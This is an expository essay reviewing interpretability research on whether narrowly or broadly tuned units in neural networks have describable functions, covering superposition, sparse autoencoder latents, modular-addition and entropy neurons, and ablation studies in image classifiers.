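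Five units form ten pairs, so in the last row each feature can have its own pair, and each unit then belongs to four pairs. If each feature is present in 1 per cent of inputs, such a unit is active on about 4 per cent of them and responds to four independent features. The units in the first row that respond to a single feature are active on at least half of all inputs. As features become rarer in this model, units become more narrowly tuned but respond to more features, contrary to the assumption in step 2.

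This comparison is between networks trained on different data, whereas a real network has both common and rare features. The result also depends on Elhage and colleagues' assumptions that features are sparse and outnumber the units. They concede that the hidden ReLU is not useful in this version, and that it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks". Researchers still use the toy model to test new methods because they know what it contains. For example, *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses it to check whether a technique for splitting a network's weights recovers the right parts.

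The toy model predicts which features will share a unit. When the team made certain features never occur together, the network tended to place them in opposite directions, and it kept features that always occurred together at right angles if it had room. Bricken and colleagues found something similar in their language model, where one neuron responds to a mixture of non-English languages. A passage is rarely in two languages at once, so sharing a neuron causes little interference. Cat faces and car fronts also rarely appear in the same part of a photograph.

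### Mixing without a shortage of units

A unit can respond to more than one feature even without superposition. For example, a layer could have two units and two features, with the feature directions along the diagonals between the units' axes. These directions are at right angles, so the features do not interfere, but each unit still responds to both. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition by whether feature directions overlap, rather than by what individual units respond to.

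Chance can also make a unit respond to unrelated features, which Lecomte and colleagues called incidental polysemanticity. *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a survey, summarises their result: random starting weights make some features collide on the same unit, and a constant fraction of these collisions can survive training even when units outnumber features. As a simplified example, suppose that each of 1,000 features has its strongest starting connection to one of 1,000 units at random, and that training then concentrates the feature on that unit. About 264 units will end up with two or more features. With 10,000 units, about 47 will. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, describes a related hypothesis that noise during training, such as randomly switching units off, makes a network represent features redundantly.

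Widening a network helps but does not fully solve the problem, because a shortage of units is not the only cause. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), networks with more neurons also had more monosemantic ones, and the number kept rising late in training, perhaps because the networks were still learning the rarest features. Starting conditions also mattered. Starting the networks with a negative bias made many neurons monosemantic without reducing accuracy, even though there were fewer neurons than features. Bricken and colleagues caution that later work on more realistic tasks suggested this result was specific to the task.

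In the most direct test of step 2, Bricken and colleagues tried to prevent superposition by training language models to keep almost all neurons silent, in some cases allowing only one to be active at a time. With only one active neuron, superposition is impossible and tuning can hardly be narrower. Yet individual neurons still responded to several unrelated things.

They explain this with a model that has a single neuron, which is either on or off. Four features, A to D, are equally common and never occur together, and each predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model can predict the next word with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise has three equally likely words to choose from. Its average cross-entropy loss, the usual measure for language models, is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires for both A and B, there are always two equally likely words,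 and the loss is lower, at ln 2, or about 0.69.

The same reasoning applies to larger networks. With 1,000 such features and 100 neurons of which one fires at a time, the best arrangement gives each neuron ten features, for a loss of ln 10, or about 2.3. Giving 99 neurons one feature each and the last neuron the other 901 would raise the loss to about 6.1. In the best arrangement, every neuron fires on 1 per cent of inputs and has a class selectivity index of 0.98, yet represents ten unrelated features. The argument depends on the loss function. Language models train on cross-entropy, the loss used here, but Bricken and colleagues note that models trained on squared error don't necessarily have the problem.

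### The rarest latents

A sparse autoencoder, which minimises squared error, should be more likely to have units that are both narrow and monosemantic, and often it is. One of Bricken and colleagues' latents responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13 per cent of the tokens in the training data. Monarch butterflies were about as rare in the AlexNet study, but only about 1 per cent of the images that activated the monarch unit showed monarchs, while 81 per cent of the tokens that activate the Arabic latent are in Arabic script. The share is 25 per cent when the latent is barely active and 98 per cent at activations above 5. Bricken and colleagues chose this latent because it was easy to check, but their blind ratings covered a broader sample, and the median interval for latents scored 12 out of 14.

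Those ratings leave out the most narrowly tuned latents. Of the main autoencoder's 4,096 latents, 168 were "dead", or active on none of 100 million examples. Another 292, about 7 per cent, were active on fewer than one in a million. Bricken and colleagues excluded both groups from their analyses. They call the second group the ultralow-density cluster and report that, anecdotally, almost none of its latents are interpretable, whereas almost all of those in the ordinary cluster are. Latents in the ordinary cluster were also rarely active. In one of the larger autoencoders, they were typically active on about one token in 100,000, compared with about one in ten million for the ultralow-density cluster.

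Neel Nanda, an outside researcher whose replication appears with the paper, trained a similar autoencoder on a different one-layer language model. He found no dead latents, but more than half were ultra-rare by his looser definition, which was being active on fewer than one token in 10,000. In almost all of these latents, the encoder weights, which determine what activates a latent, pointed in nearly the same direction. On one input, 95 per cent of them fired at once. He found the same direction when he trained another autoencoder from a different random start, but he could not work out what it meant.

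Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) reports that the latents in the cluster put almost all their encoder weight on the few neurons that are weakly active across the whole dataset. The researchers suspect that these latents rarely fire because they never learned to represent anything useful, so training reduced their activity each time they fired. If so, their rarity is a by-product of failed training, and they have no meaning.

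Rare latents are also hard to check for a pattern. If a latent is active on fewer than one example in a million, a reader has fewer than 100 cases to examine among 100 million examples. Failing to see a pattern is therefore weaker evidence that none exists than it would be for a common latent. The shared encoder direction is stronger evidence, because we would not expect latents for thousands of different rare features to have nearly identical input weights.

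### Several meanings for one unit

*The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) argues that autoencoders create mixtures of their own, because a latent becomes polysemantic when features often occur together. The sparsity penalty may explain why. If two features with directions at right angles are both present at strength 1, two separate latents incur a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. A single latent that points halfway between them can reproduce the same activations with a coefficient of 1.41, and so a smaller penalty, even if the features have no connection beyond appearing together.

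The paper distinguishes co-occurrence from correlation, since two independent features that each occur in 90 per cent of inputs are both present in 81 per cent of them. On this account, an autoencoder gains little by merging two rare, independent features, but it might merge rare ones that usually appear together, such as a legal phrase and the punctuation around it. In the toy model, by contrast, features that never occur together are the best candidates for sharing a unit. A narrowly tuned neuron may therefore mix features because they rarely occur together, while a narrowly tuned latent may mix them because they usually do.

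A unit with several meanings can be given several descriptions. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) argues against assigning one concept to a whole neuron and looks instead at different ranges of its activation. As evidence of mixing, it finds the 30 per cent of GPT-2 neurons that respond most strongly to each class in a dataset and measures how much these sets overlap. For IMDB, a collection of film reviews sorted into positive and negative, the overlap was over 60 per cent, about twice what two random sets of that size would share. But overlap between two related classes is weak evidence that a neuron has two unrelated meanings. The neurons might be responding to film reviews in general, which would make them monosemantic with respect to a feature that the dataset did not label.

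Using several descriptions for one unit also carries a risk, because with enough of them a tester could describe any unit. "Tuesday or tubas" accurately describes unit B, and so does a list of every input that activates it. An additional description is useful only if it predicts activations on text that the tester did not use to write it.

### One thing or two

All of this assumes that people can tell when two things are unrelated, and researchers usually judge that by human categories. For example, a unit that responds to "Japan" and "Empire of Japan" might represent one feature, the country, or two, the present state and the one that fought the Second World War. Counting one feature or two determines whether the unit is polysemantic, as with the unit for cats and dogs, but it doesn't affect predictions of the unit's activity, because "Japan" covers both.

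A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about money and texts about rivers also looks polysemantic if judged by meaning, but it may be responding to the word before the network has worked out which sense applies. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that standard measures cannot distinguish this from superposition. It concludes that shared word form explains most of what they detect, and superposition only a small part.

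One way to avoid relying on human categories is to judge whether features are unrelated by how the data was generated. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) points out that when features are independent random variables that do not interact in generating the data, we can confidently call a neuron that combines them polysemantic. This works for artificial data, but nobody has a full description of the process that generates photographs or English prose, and almost everything in them is related to something else.

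Elhage and colleagues prefer to define a feature as a property that a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron to. By that definition, cat faces and car fronts are two features if such a network would reliably give each its own neuron. They prefer this to defining a feature as any property people can understand, because that would exclude useful properties nobody has thought of yet.

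Larger autoencoders separate things that smaller ones combine, but this splitting has no obvious end. Bricken and colleagues trained autoencoders of increasing size on the same model and looked for latents that respond to base64, a way of writing computer data as strings of letters and digits. They found one among 512 latents, three among 4,096, and many more among 16,384. One of the larger autoencoders had over a hundred latents that respond mainly to the word "the", each in a different kind of text. If things counted as different features whenever an autoencoder could separate them, "the" in physics and "the" in mathematics would be different features. A later update on the Transformer Circuits Thread, where Anthropic's interpretability team publishes its work, reports no clear evidence that such latents are a model's "true features" and leaves open whether features are just a useful abstraction.

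Given this uncertainty, a defender of step 2 can reply that an apparent mixture may be a single feature that nobody has named. For example, one of the three base64 latents seemed to follow no rule but turned out to respond to ordinary text written in base64. The researchers discovered this after noticing that it responded strongly to a string that decodes to six spaces. They decoded its other top examples and found ordinary text, which they did not find in the top examples for the other two latents.

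The claim that a unit's seemingly unrelated inputs share an undescribed feature carries little weight unless someone proposes a description of that feature and tests it. For the InceptionV1 unit that responds to cat faces and car fronts, one might suggest that both have two round, shiny spots above a horizontal band. If that is the feature, the unit should also respond to owls and some electrical sockets, and much less to a cat with its eyes covered. A description that fits only the cats and cars already seen does not identify a shared feature.

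The connections into the unit offer another test. If the unit responds to a layout that cats and cars share, roughly the same units in earlier layers should drive it on both. If earlier units for fur and whiskers drive it on cats, while others for metal and glass drive it on cars, the mixture looks real. A larger network or autoencoder can also help if the tester checks how the separated parts relate. The base64 latents that split apart still had similar directions and promoted largely the same next tokens, which suggests one broad feature with subdivisions. Parts with nothing in common would suggest that the original unit was a mixture.

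Comparing networks trained from different random starts does not settle whether a unit that responds to both cats and cars represents a single feature or a mixture. If mixtures arose purely by chance, a combination that recurred across networks would probably be a single feature. But Elhage and colleagues found that how features were grouped in their toy models depended strongly on which features occur together in the data. Networks trained on the same photographs could therefore keep producing a cat-and-car unit because cat faces and car fronts rarely appear in the same place.

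## A broadly active unit can have a simple function

According to step 3 of the inference, narrow units have a describable function and broad units do not. The ultralow-density latents count against the first half, since they are extremely narrow and nobody can say what they do. The second half is false if a unit can be active on much of its input and still have a function that can be described in a sentence.

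A unit can be active on most inputs and still track a single quantity, just as a speedometer gives a reading throughout a journey and the reading always means speed. The sentiment neuron's activation, for example, follows how positive or negative a text is. Other units track a phase in a cycle, or how confident a language model is about its next word. Selectivity indices and lists of strongest examples suit such units badly, because both are meant to pick out the few inputs that stand out.

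### Neurons that respond in waves

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on modular addition. Given two whole numbers $a$ and $b$ from 0 to 112, the network had to output the remainder when $a + b$ is divided by 113. For example, the answer for 100 and 50 is 37. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs and eventually got nearly all the others right too. The team studied its weights and activations and worked out how it computed the answers.

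The network treats the numbers as points on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. It turns $a$ into an angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ for some whole number $k$ (the frequency), and represents the angle by its sine and cosine. Adding numbers then becomes adding angles, which start again after a full turn just as remainders start again after 112. The network used five frequencies, with $k$ = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and its score for each possible answer $c$ was close to

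$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. With a single frequency, the network could barely distinguish some answers. At $k = 14$, for example, an answer that is wrong by 8 still gets 0.998. At $k = 35$ the same wrong answer gets −0.990, so the sum has a clear peak only at the right answer.

The hidden neurons supply the ingredients. As *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) summarises the finding, most of them are well described by nine terms that share one frequency:

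$$n(a,b) \approx \beta_0 + \beta_1\cos wa + \beta_2\sin wa + \beta_3\cos wb + \beta_4\sin wb + \beta_5\cos wa\cos wb + \beta_6\cos wa\sin wb + \beta_7\sin wa\cos wb + \beta_8\sin wa\sin wb$$

For 433 of the 512 neurons, a formula of this kind explained over 85 per cent of the variance in activation. The four products at the end matter most, because they are what the addition formulas for angles require:

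$$\cos w(a+b) = \cos wa\cos wb - \sin wa\sin wb$$
$$\sin w(a+b) = \sin wa\cos wb + \cos wa\sin wb$$

Each neuron mixes these products with the other terms. The output weights combine the neurons so that little remains except the sine and cosine of $w(a+b)$. For $k = 14$, for example, one such weighted sum was $44.6\cos wa\cos wb - 43.6\sin wa\sin wb$, which is almost exactly a multiple of $\cos w(a+b)$.

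The usual measures would describe these units badly, as a simplified neuron that computes $\text{ReLU}(\cos wa + \cos wb)$ shows. It is active on about half of all pairs, including about half of the pairs for every possible answer. If we treat the 113 answers as classes, its class selectivity index is only about 0.22. Its strongest inputs would also be misleading. The first neuron in Nanda and colleagues' network has frequency 42, and a wave of that frequency that peaks at 0 is almost as high at 35 and 78, with its next highest values at 43 and 70. Someone who saw only 0, 35, 78, 43 and 70 would probably call the neuron polysemantic, although one short formula generates the whole list.

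When the team replaced the activations of all 433 neurons with the values the formula predicts, the network's loss rose by 3 per cent and its accuracy did not change. When they kept only the parts of the hidden layer's activity that follow the sine and cosine of $w(a+b)$, the loss fell by 77 per cent, so the rest had been slightly hurting performance. Removing the ten directions that carry this information to the output raised the loss to 5.27, worse than random guessing (about 4.73). The description therefore covers the neurons' whole range of activity and their effect, which most descriptions of narrow units do not.

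One such network is enough to show that a broadly active unit can have a describable function, but it is little evidence of how often such units do in larger models. The task is tiny, and its mathematics was known beforehand. Even on this task, 79 neurons fitted the formula less well, and four networks trained from other random starts used different sets of three or four frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also reports that changing the training settings can produce a different mechanism altogether.

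### Neurons that adjust confidence

Language models have units whose function is almost as easy to state. Understanding them requires knowing how a model produces its predictions. It first normalises the final residual stream by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. It then multiplies the result by a table of weights, the unembedding matrix, to get a score for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities. Anything that increases the standard deviation therefore shrinks all the scores.

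Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, looked for neurons with unusually large weights. Training penalises large weights, so a neuron that keeps them is probably useful. One neuron in the final layer of a GPT-2 model had the fifteenth-largest weights of all, yet its direct effect on the token scores varied less from token to token than any other neuron's. It writes mostly in directions that have very little effect on the unembedding matrix's output. But those directions still count towards the standard deviation that layer normalisation divides by, so the neuron can scale down all the scores together.

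Suppose three possible next words have scores of 4, 2 and 0, which give probabilities of about 87, 12 and 2 per cent. If the neuron doubles the standard deviation, the scores become 2, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. The ranking is the same, but the prediction is less certain. Entropy measures this uncertainty, which is why the neuron is called an "entropy neuron". When Gurnee and colleagues fixed the neuron's activation at higher and higher values, entropy rose sharply while the rank of the correct token barely moved. They also found a neuron one layer earlier that writes nearly the opposite pattern and makes predictions more certain.

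Forcing a neuron to an artificial value shows the effects it can have, but not its role in ordinary use. Gurnee and colleagues note this limitation, and they saw cases where raising the activation lowered entropy. Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) therefore started from the neurons' natural activity in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*. They studied six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small. The model's unembedding matrix turns 768 numbers into 50,257 scores. About a dozen directions in that 768-number space have almost no effect on any score, and the six neurons write almost exclusively to those directions.

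The team replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured how much the model's loss changed over 25,600 tokens. They then repeated the test with the normalisation scale held fixed. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two results did not differ significantly. For the entropy neurons, fixing the scale removed a substantial part of the effect, and for some nearly all of it. Normalisation accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the entropy neurons' effect in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2. It accounted for only 30 to 40 per cent in the Pythia and Gemma models, so most of the effect there must have another explanation.

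One of the six, neuron 2378 in the last layer, makes the model less confident in its predictions. This slightly increases the loss when the model is right but prevents very large losses when it is confidently wrong. In one example, the model was about to continue "Mes" with "otherapy", and the neuron made it less confident in that mistake. The neuron is especially active when text repeats itself, which makes GPT-2 very confident. The team gave the model 100 tokens twice in a row and, during the second copy, held the neuron at or below its average level from the first. Entropy fell by up to 70 per cent, compared with up to 20 per cent for repeated phrases in natural text.

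Repetition occurs in text on any subject, so a list of the neuron's strongest examples would probably seem to cover unrelated topics. Entropy neurons show that a clear function need not correspond to any subject matter, but they are weaker evidence about broad activity because Stolfo and colleagues do not report how often these neurons are active. Sparse autoencoders provide better evidence about broad activity.

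### Latents that fire all the time

Sparse autoencoders are trained to keep their latents mostly inactive, but some latents are active on 10 to 50 per cent of tokens. Researchers have suspected that these dense latents are a defect of the method, and some have added training penalties to remove them. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* tests that suspicion on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google.

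The researchers took an autoencoder trained on one of the model's last layers, deleted the directions of its dense latents from that layer's activations, and trained a new autoencoder on what remained. If the training procedure produced dense latents regardless of the data, the new autoencoder should have had about as many as the first, but it had almost none. When they instead deleted the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents as a control, dense latents appeared again. The result was the same for autoencoders with 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training did not reduce the number of dense latents.

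So the density comes from something in the model's activations. Part of the reason may be that a latent can't be negative, so an autoencoder needs two of them for a quantity that varies in both directions, one for each side of zero. If the quantity is above zero about half the time, each latent is active on about half the tokens, even though the pair tracks only one thing. Most of the very dense latents do come in pairs with nearly opposite weights, so that each pair represents a single line through the space of activations.

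The researchers sorted dense latents into six groups, using an automated test for each.

| Group | What the latent follows | Test for membership |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Distance from the start of the sentence, paragraph or text | Rank correlation beyond ±0.4 |
| Context binding | One of the main topics of the current passage | Steering changes the text as predicted in over 75% of the cases where it has an effect |
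| Null space | Directions that barely affect token scores; in some cases, confidence | Over a fifth of the encoder weight lies in ten such directions |
| Alphabet | First letter of the next token | At least 90 of the 100 tokens it most promotes, or most suppresses, share an initial |
| Meaningful words | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, as opposed to words such as "the" | Discrimination score (AUC) above 0.75, where 0.5 is chance |
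| Principal component | The direction in which the model's activations vary most | Cosine similarity above 0.75 |

The null-space group connects these latents to entropy neurons. At the layer used for the retraining test, the group includes about 40 per cent of the dense latents, and 75 per cent of the latents in the group are dense. Removing the direction of one such latent changed the entropy of the model's predictions far more than removing those of randomly chosen latents, and the change was much smaller when the researchers froze the normalisation scale. This latent is active on more than a tenth of tokens, and its function is to help set the model's confidence.

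The other groups vary in how much they explain. A latent that tracks the distance from the start of a sentence has an obvious use, since the model has to predict when a full stop is due. But the principal-component group is defined by geometry, and the researchers could not readily interpret most of its latents. Some null-space latents had a negligible effect on entropy. Together, the six groups cover less than half of the dense latents, even with fairly lenient tests.

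### What a unit sends on

Breadth tells us little about a unit's function because it describes which inputs activate the unit, not how the unit affects the network's output. Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) made this general argument in *Network model of shape-from-shading*. They trained a small network to compute the curvature of surfaces from shaded images, and its hidden units came to respond to patterns much like those that drive the visual cortex neurons that neuroscientists since Hubel and Wiesel have called edge or bar detectors. A researcher who looked only at the hidden units' responses would have given them the same labels, even though the network used them to measure curvature.

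The units' role became clear only from their connections to the output. Lehky and Sejnowski call a unit's pattern of outgoing connections its projective field, by analogy with its receptive field, the pattern of input that drives it. Their subtitle states that function arises from both. Two units with identical receptive fields could therefore have different functions, like the enrichment and depletion neurons described earlier. Tuning, whether narrow or broad, is a property of the receptive field alone, so it cannot establish a unit's function.

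Gurnee and colleagues found another mismatch between when a neuron is active and what it does, in neurons that lower the probability of a set of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050. These suppression neurons are active far more often when the next token does belong to the set, presumably because they respond when such a token is plausible but not certain. Someone who looked only at when the year neuron is active would think it predicts years, when it actually makes them less likely.

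More recent work also describes units by their effects on the model's output. Gur-Arieh and colleagues propose two ways to find these effects, either listing the tokens that a unit's output weights favour or amplifying the unit to see which tokens become more likely. The resulting descriptions are often more abstract than those based on activating inputs. Combinations of input-based and output-based methods were best at predicting both what activates a unit and what it does.

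The modular-addition neurons show what a complete account of both sides looks like. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) studies a simpler network, without attention, in which each neuron again has one frequency, and its incoming and outgoing waves are aligned. In simplified form, suppose that a neuron's wave is shifted by a phase $\varphi$. Part of its activation then follows $\cos(w(a+b) + 2\varphi)$. If its outgoing weight for answer $c$ is $\cos(wc + 2\varphi)$, its contribution to that answer's score is

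$$\cos(w(a+b)+2\varphi)\,\cos(wc+2\varphi) = \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(w(a+b-c)) + \tfrac{1}{2}\cos(w(a+b+c)+4\varphi)$$

The first term is the useful one, and it is the same for every neuron in the group. The second depends on $\varphi$ and cancels across the group if the neurons' phases are evenly spread around the circle. The paper reports this kind of symmetry within each frequency group. Someone who studied only the neuron's input side would see a wave, but not that other neurons in the group cancel its errors.

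Examining a unit's outputs can also fail to reveal its function. A list of the tokens that an entropy neuron favours is nearly useless, because the neuron hardly favours any token over another. Stolfo and colleagues point out that standard methods, which trace a neuron's direct effect on the scores, would miss it. Null-space latents are similarly hard to interpret from their outputs, because the tokens they promote are mostly ones that rarely appeared in training. To discover what these units do, researchers had to intervene on them and measure the whole distribution of predictions.

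### When breadth means noise

Step 3 could still hold as a rule of thumb despite these cases, and there is evidence for that view. Gurnee and colleagues compared GPT-2 models trained from five random starts, looking for neurons that were active on the same inputs in every model. In GPT-2 medium, only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons met their threshold for being universal. These neurons usually had clear interpretations and were typically active less often than others in the same layer. The very broadly active neurons were mostly not universal. Almost all of them had input and output weights pointing in nearly opposite directions, which the team lists as unexplained. However, some universal neurons were position neurons, whose activation depends on how far into the text a token is and not on which token it is.

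*Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* also suggests that some dense latents are noisy sums of many sparse features, which would make them mixtures like those that superposition produces in neurons. It also warns that latents that are nearly always active together may divide up the model's real quantities in the wrong way. For example, if a model tracks position in the sentence and position in the paragraph along two directions, two latents that each blend the two positions could reconstruct the activations just as well as latents that separate them, but neither would match a quantity the model uses. The retraining test can't rule this out, because deleting the space spanned by the two directions would remove both the blends and the real quantities.

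Breadth also makes a wrong description harder to catch. A unit that has nothing to do with its description will still be active at its usual rate on the tokens the description covers. If the unit is active on one token in 1,000, someone who checks twenty of these tokens will almost certainly find no activity and discard the description. If the unit is active on half of all tokens, about ten of the twenty will seem to confirm the description.

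A description that is only roughly right can score well for the same reason. Many of the "meaningful word" latents in early layers had an AUC of about 0.8. For two yes-or-no variables, the AUC is the average of the shares of active and inactive tokens that the description labels correctly. If both shares are 80 per cent, the description is wrong for about 40,000 of the roughly 200,000 tokens in the test. A category made up of nouns and proper nouns also predicted these latents well, so the score doesn't establish which description is right, or whether either is.

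Descriptions of context-binding latents can be too specific or too general. When the researchers gave a language model five examples of one such latent's activity from a single text, it produced specific descriptions, such as mentions of the rock band Greta Van Fleet in one case and childhood trauma in another. These descriptions don't fit the latent's activity in the next text. When the examples came from different texts, the descriptions became so general (a reference to some specific concept, for instance) that they would fit almost any passage.

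The researchers propose that the latent has no fixed subject and marks whichever main idea is current in a passage. To test this, they amplified one latent of a pair while Gemma wrote a continuation, then asked another language model which latent's earlier examples the continuation resembled. The answer was unclear in 2 to 5 per cent of cases when the examples came from the same passage, compared with 53 to 80 per cent when they came from other passages. This supports the researchers' interpretation, though they can't rule out that the latent represents some abstract property that nobody has managed to put into words.

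## Whether the network depends on its selective units

Step 4 of the inference, that knowing a unit's tuning explains part of what the network does, can be true only if the network uses the unit. People easily assume it does because, as Meta AI (2020) explains in a post on class selectivity, it is natural to think of units that activate only for images of cats as the "cat" part of the network. If they are, removing them should make the network worse at recognising cats. Several teams have tested this by ablating units in image classifiers, and at first their results seemed to conflict.

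### Selectivity and overall accuracy

Morcos and colleagues ran the test on three networks: a small fully connected network that reads handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network that sorts the small photographs in CIFAR-10 into ten classes, and a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. They set one unit's activation to zero for every test image, recorded how much the network's loss rose, and repeated this for the other units. They then compared the rise in loss for each unit with its class selectivity index.

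If the selective units mattered most, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage done by removing it would be close to 1. For the digit network it was 0.095. For the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so removing a selective unit tended to do less damage than removing an unselective one. In the ImageNet network, the selective units mattered no more than the rest. Repeating the tests with mutual information, which measures how much information of any kind a unit's activation carries about the class, gave much the same results.

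Morcos and colleagues suggested that highly selective units may even be harmful, and that studying them to understand a network may be misleading. They based the suggestion of harm partly on networks trained with batch normalization, which rescales activations during training and usually improves a network. The units in these networks were less selective, and the networks withstood ablation better. But batch normalization changes many things about a network, so we can't conclude from this comparison that the lower selectivity is what helps.

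They also found that networks trained on shuffled labels, which can only be memorised, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on true labels as the team removed units. Among 200 networks of the same design trained on the same CIFAR-10 images, the five that did best on new images tolerated the removal of units better than the five that did worst. Removing one unit may therefore have little effect because the network learned its task well, whatever that unit is tuned to.

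### Damage to particular classes

Overall accuracy is an average, so it can hide large changes in a few classes. In *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018) repeated the experiment but measured accuracy for each class. In an AlexNet trained to sort photographs of places into 365 categories, removing a filter that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy on youth hostels fell by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a filter that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall category by 50 percentage points.

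With 365 categories of equal size, a 50-point drop in one category would lower overall accuracy by only 0.14 points. Removing the bed filter caused about 46 more errors on youth hostels and 30 more on bedrooms, out of 200 test images in each category. Across all 73,000 images, the net increase was only about 150 errors, partly because accuracy rose slightly in some categories. For more than half of the filters in the last convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy by over 10 points in at least one category, but removing any single filter changed overall accuracy by less than one point.

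Zhou and colleagues looked for the worst result among 365 categories, and almost any disturbance will hurt some category by chance, so they ran a control. They randomly rotated the layer so that each new coordinate was a blend of all the filters, deleted one coordinate, and rotated the layer back. Deleting a random blend did less damage to its worst-hit category than deleting a real filter did. The difference in overall accuracy was small.

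The more selective a filter was, the more accuracy dropped in its worst-hit category. So the two studies agree about overall accuracy but disagree about how to measure the damage. Accuracy on bedrooms is more relevant to someone who wants to know what a bed filter does. Entity cells in a language model, which respond to one person or place, should be tested the same way, because general text would rarely activate them.

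A more demanding test is whether a unit's tuning predicts which category will lose the most accuracy when the unit is removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict this from a filter's selectivity for every category, using three networks for training and two others for testing. Its prediction was correct for 38 per cent of filters, compared with about 0.3 per cent for a random guess among 365 categories. Tuning is therefore informative, but the prediction was wrong for most filters. Some of those errors were presumably near misses, such as predicting the bedroom when the youth hostel lost more accuracy.

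Removing a filter also sometimes hurt categories that share a feature no category label captures. In an AlexNet trained on ImageNet, one filter responded to trade signs on a white background. Removing it hurt the categories ambulance, tow truck and pop bottle, which have little in common except lettering. Labelling this filter by its best class would have missed that connection.

### Copies, layers and dead units

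Removing a unit may also have little effect because other units do the same job. Suppose that five units all respond to monarch butterflies, that each adds 1 to the network's score for that class, and that the best rival class scores 1.5. Removing any one unit lowers the monarch score from 5 to 4, which changes no answers, so ablating the units one at a time would make each look unimportant. Removing four of them together lowers the score to 1, and the network then gets every monarch wrong.

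For this reason, Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, removed units cumulatively. They trained fully connected networks on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and CIFAR-10, with 35 to 50 copies of each setting. They ranked the units and removed them in order, starting from either end of the ranking. One ranking used mutual information. Another used a selectivity measure that compares the distribution of a unit's activation $T$ for one class with its distribution over all classes:

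$$\max_{y} D_{KL}\left(P_{T \mid Y=y} \,\|\, P_T\right)$$

Here $D_{KL}$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two distributions are the same and grows as they diverge. With ten equally common classes, a unit that is active for every image of one class and inactive for the rest scores log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, on the selectivity measure, but its mutual information with the class is only 0.47 bits. A unit that is active for every image of five classes and inactive for the rest scores 1 bit on both measures, so the two measures rank these units in opposite order.

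Amjad and colleagues confirmed that neither measure was a good guide to importance when they ranked the units of the whole network together. But when they ranked each layer separately in networks that used ReLU, removing the highest-ranked units generally did more damage than removing units at random, and removing the lowest-ranked did less.

They explain the reversal as an instance of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Units in later layers tend to be more selective, but removing one does less damage because later layers have more redundancy. An invented example with three units in each of two layers shows the effect.

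| Layer | Selectivity of its units | Damage from removing each |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 | 5, 6, 7 |
| Late | 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 | 1, 2, 3 |

Within each layer, the more selective unit always matters more, and the rank correlation is 1. Across all six units it is −0.54.

This can't fully explain the earlier result, because Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation for each layer separately. The early layers of their CIFAR-10 network produced most of the negative correlation, and the later layers showed no relationship. Other differences between the studies probably matter too. Amjad and colleagues removed units in groups, while Morcos and colleagues compared each unit's selectivity with the damage from removing that unit alone. Morcos and colleagues also used batch normalization in their convolutional networks, and Amjad and colleagues report that the link between selectivity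 and importance was weak in their own networks trained that way.

Inactive units account for part of the positive link between selectivity and importance. In the third hidden layer of the CIFAR-10 network, only about 70 of the 250 units were active at all. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify anything, while removing the other 180 had almost no effect. An inactive unit scores zero for both selectivity and importance, so a layer with many inactive units will show a correlation even if selectivity makes no difference among the active ones.

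The next layer of the same network had 500 units and a good deal of redundancy. Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 of the highest-ranked units before the network could no longer classify, but 100 of those 250 were enough for full accuracy.

Training can increase redundancy. Zhou and colleagues retrained their AlexNet with dropout on the last convolutional layer, which switches off a random half of the filters for each batch of images, so the network can't rely on any one filter. The damage from removing single filters in that layer fell greatly, as did the number of interpretable filters. In the layer before it, which had no dropout, the damage from removing single filters increased. The importance of a selective unit therefore depends partly on training, and can differ between networks with similar accuracy.

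### The limits of ablation

Measuring accuracy over all test images understates the importance of narrow units. In an image classifier, setting a unit to zero changes nothing for images on which it was already zero. A unit that is active on one image in 1,000 can therefore change at most 0.1 per cent of the answers, even if the network depends on it for all of those images. A broad unit that affects one answer in a hundred would look ten times as important. Measuring accuracy only on the images that activate the unit, or on the classes it is thought to help identify, avoids this bias.

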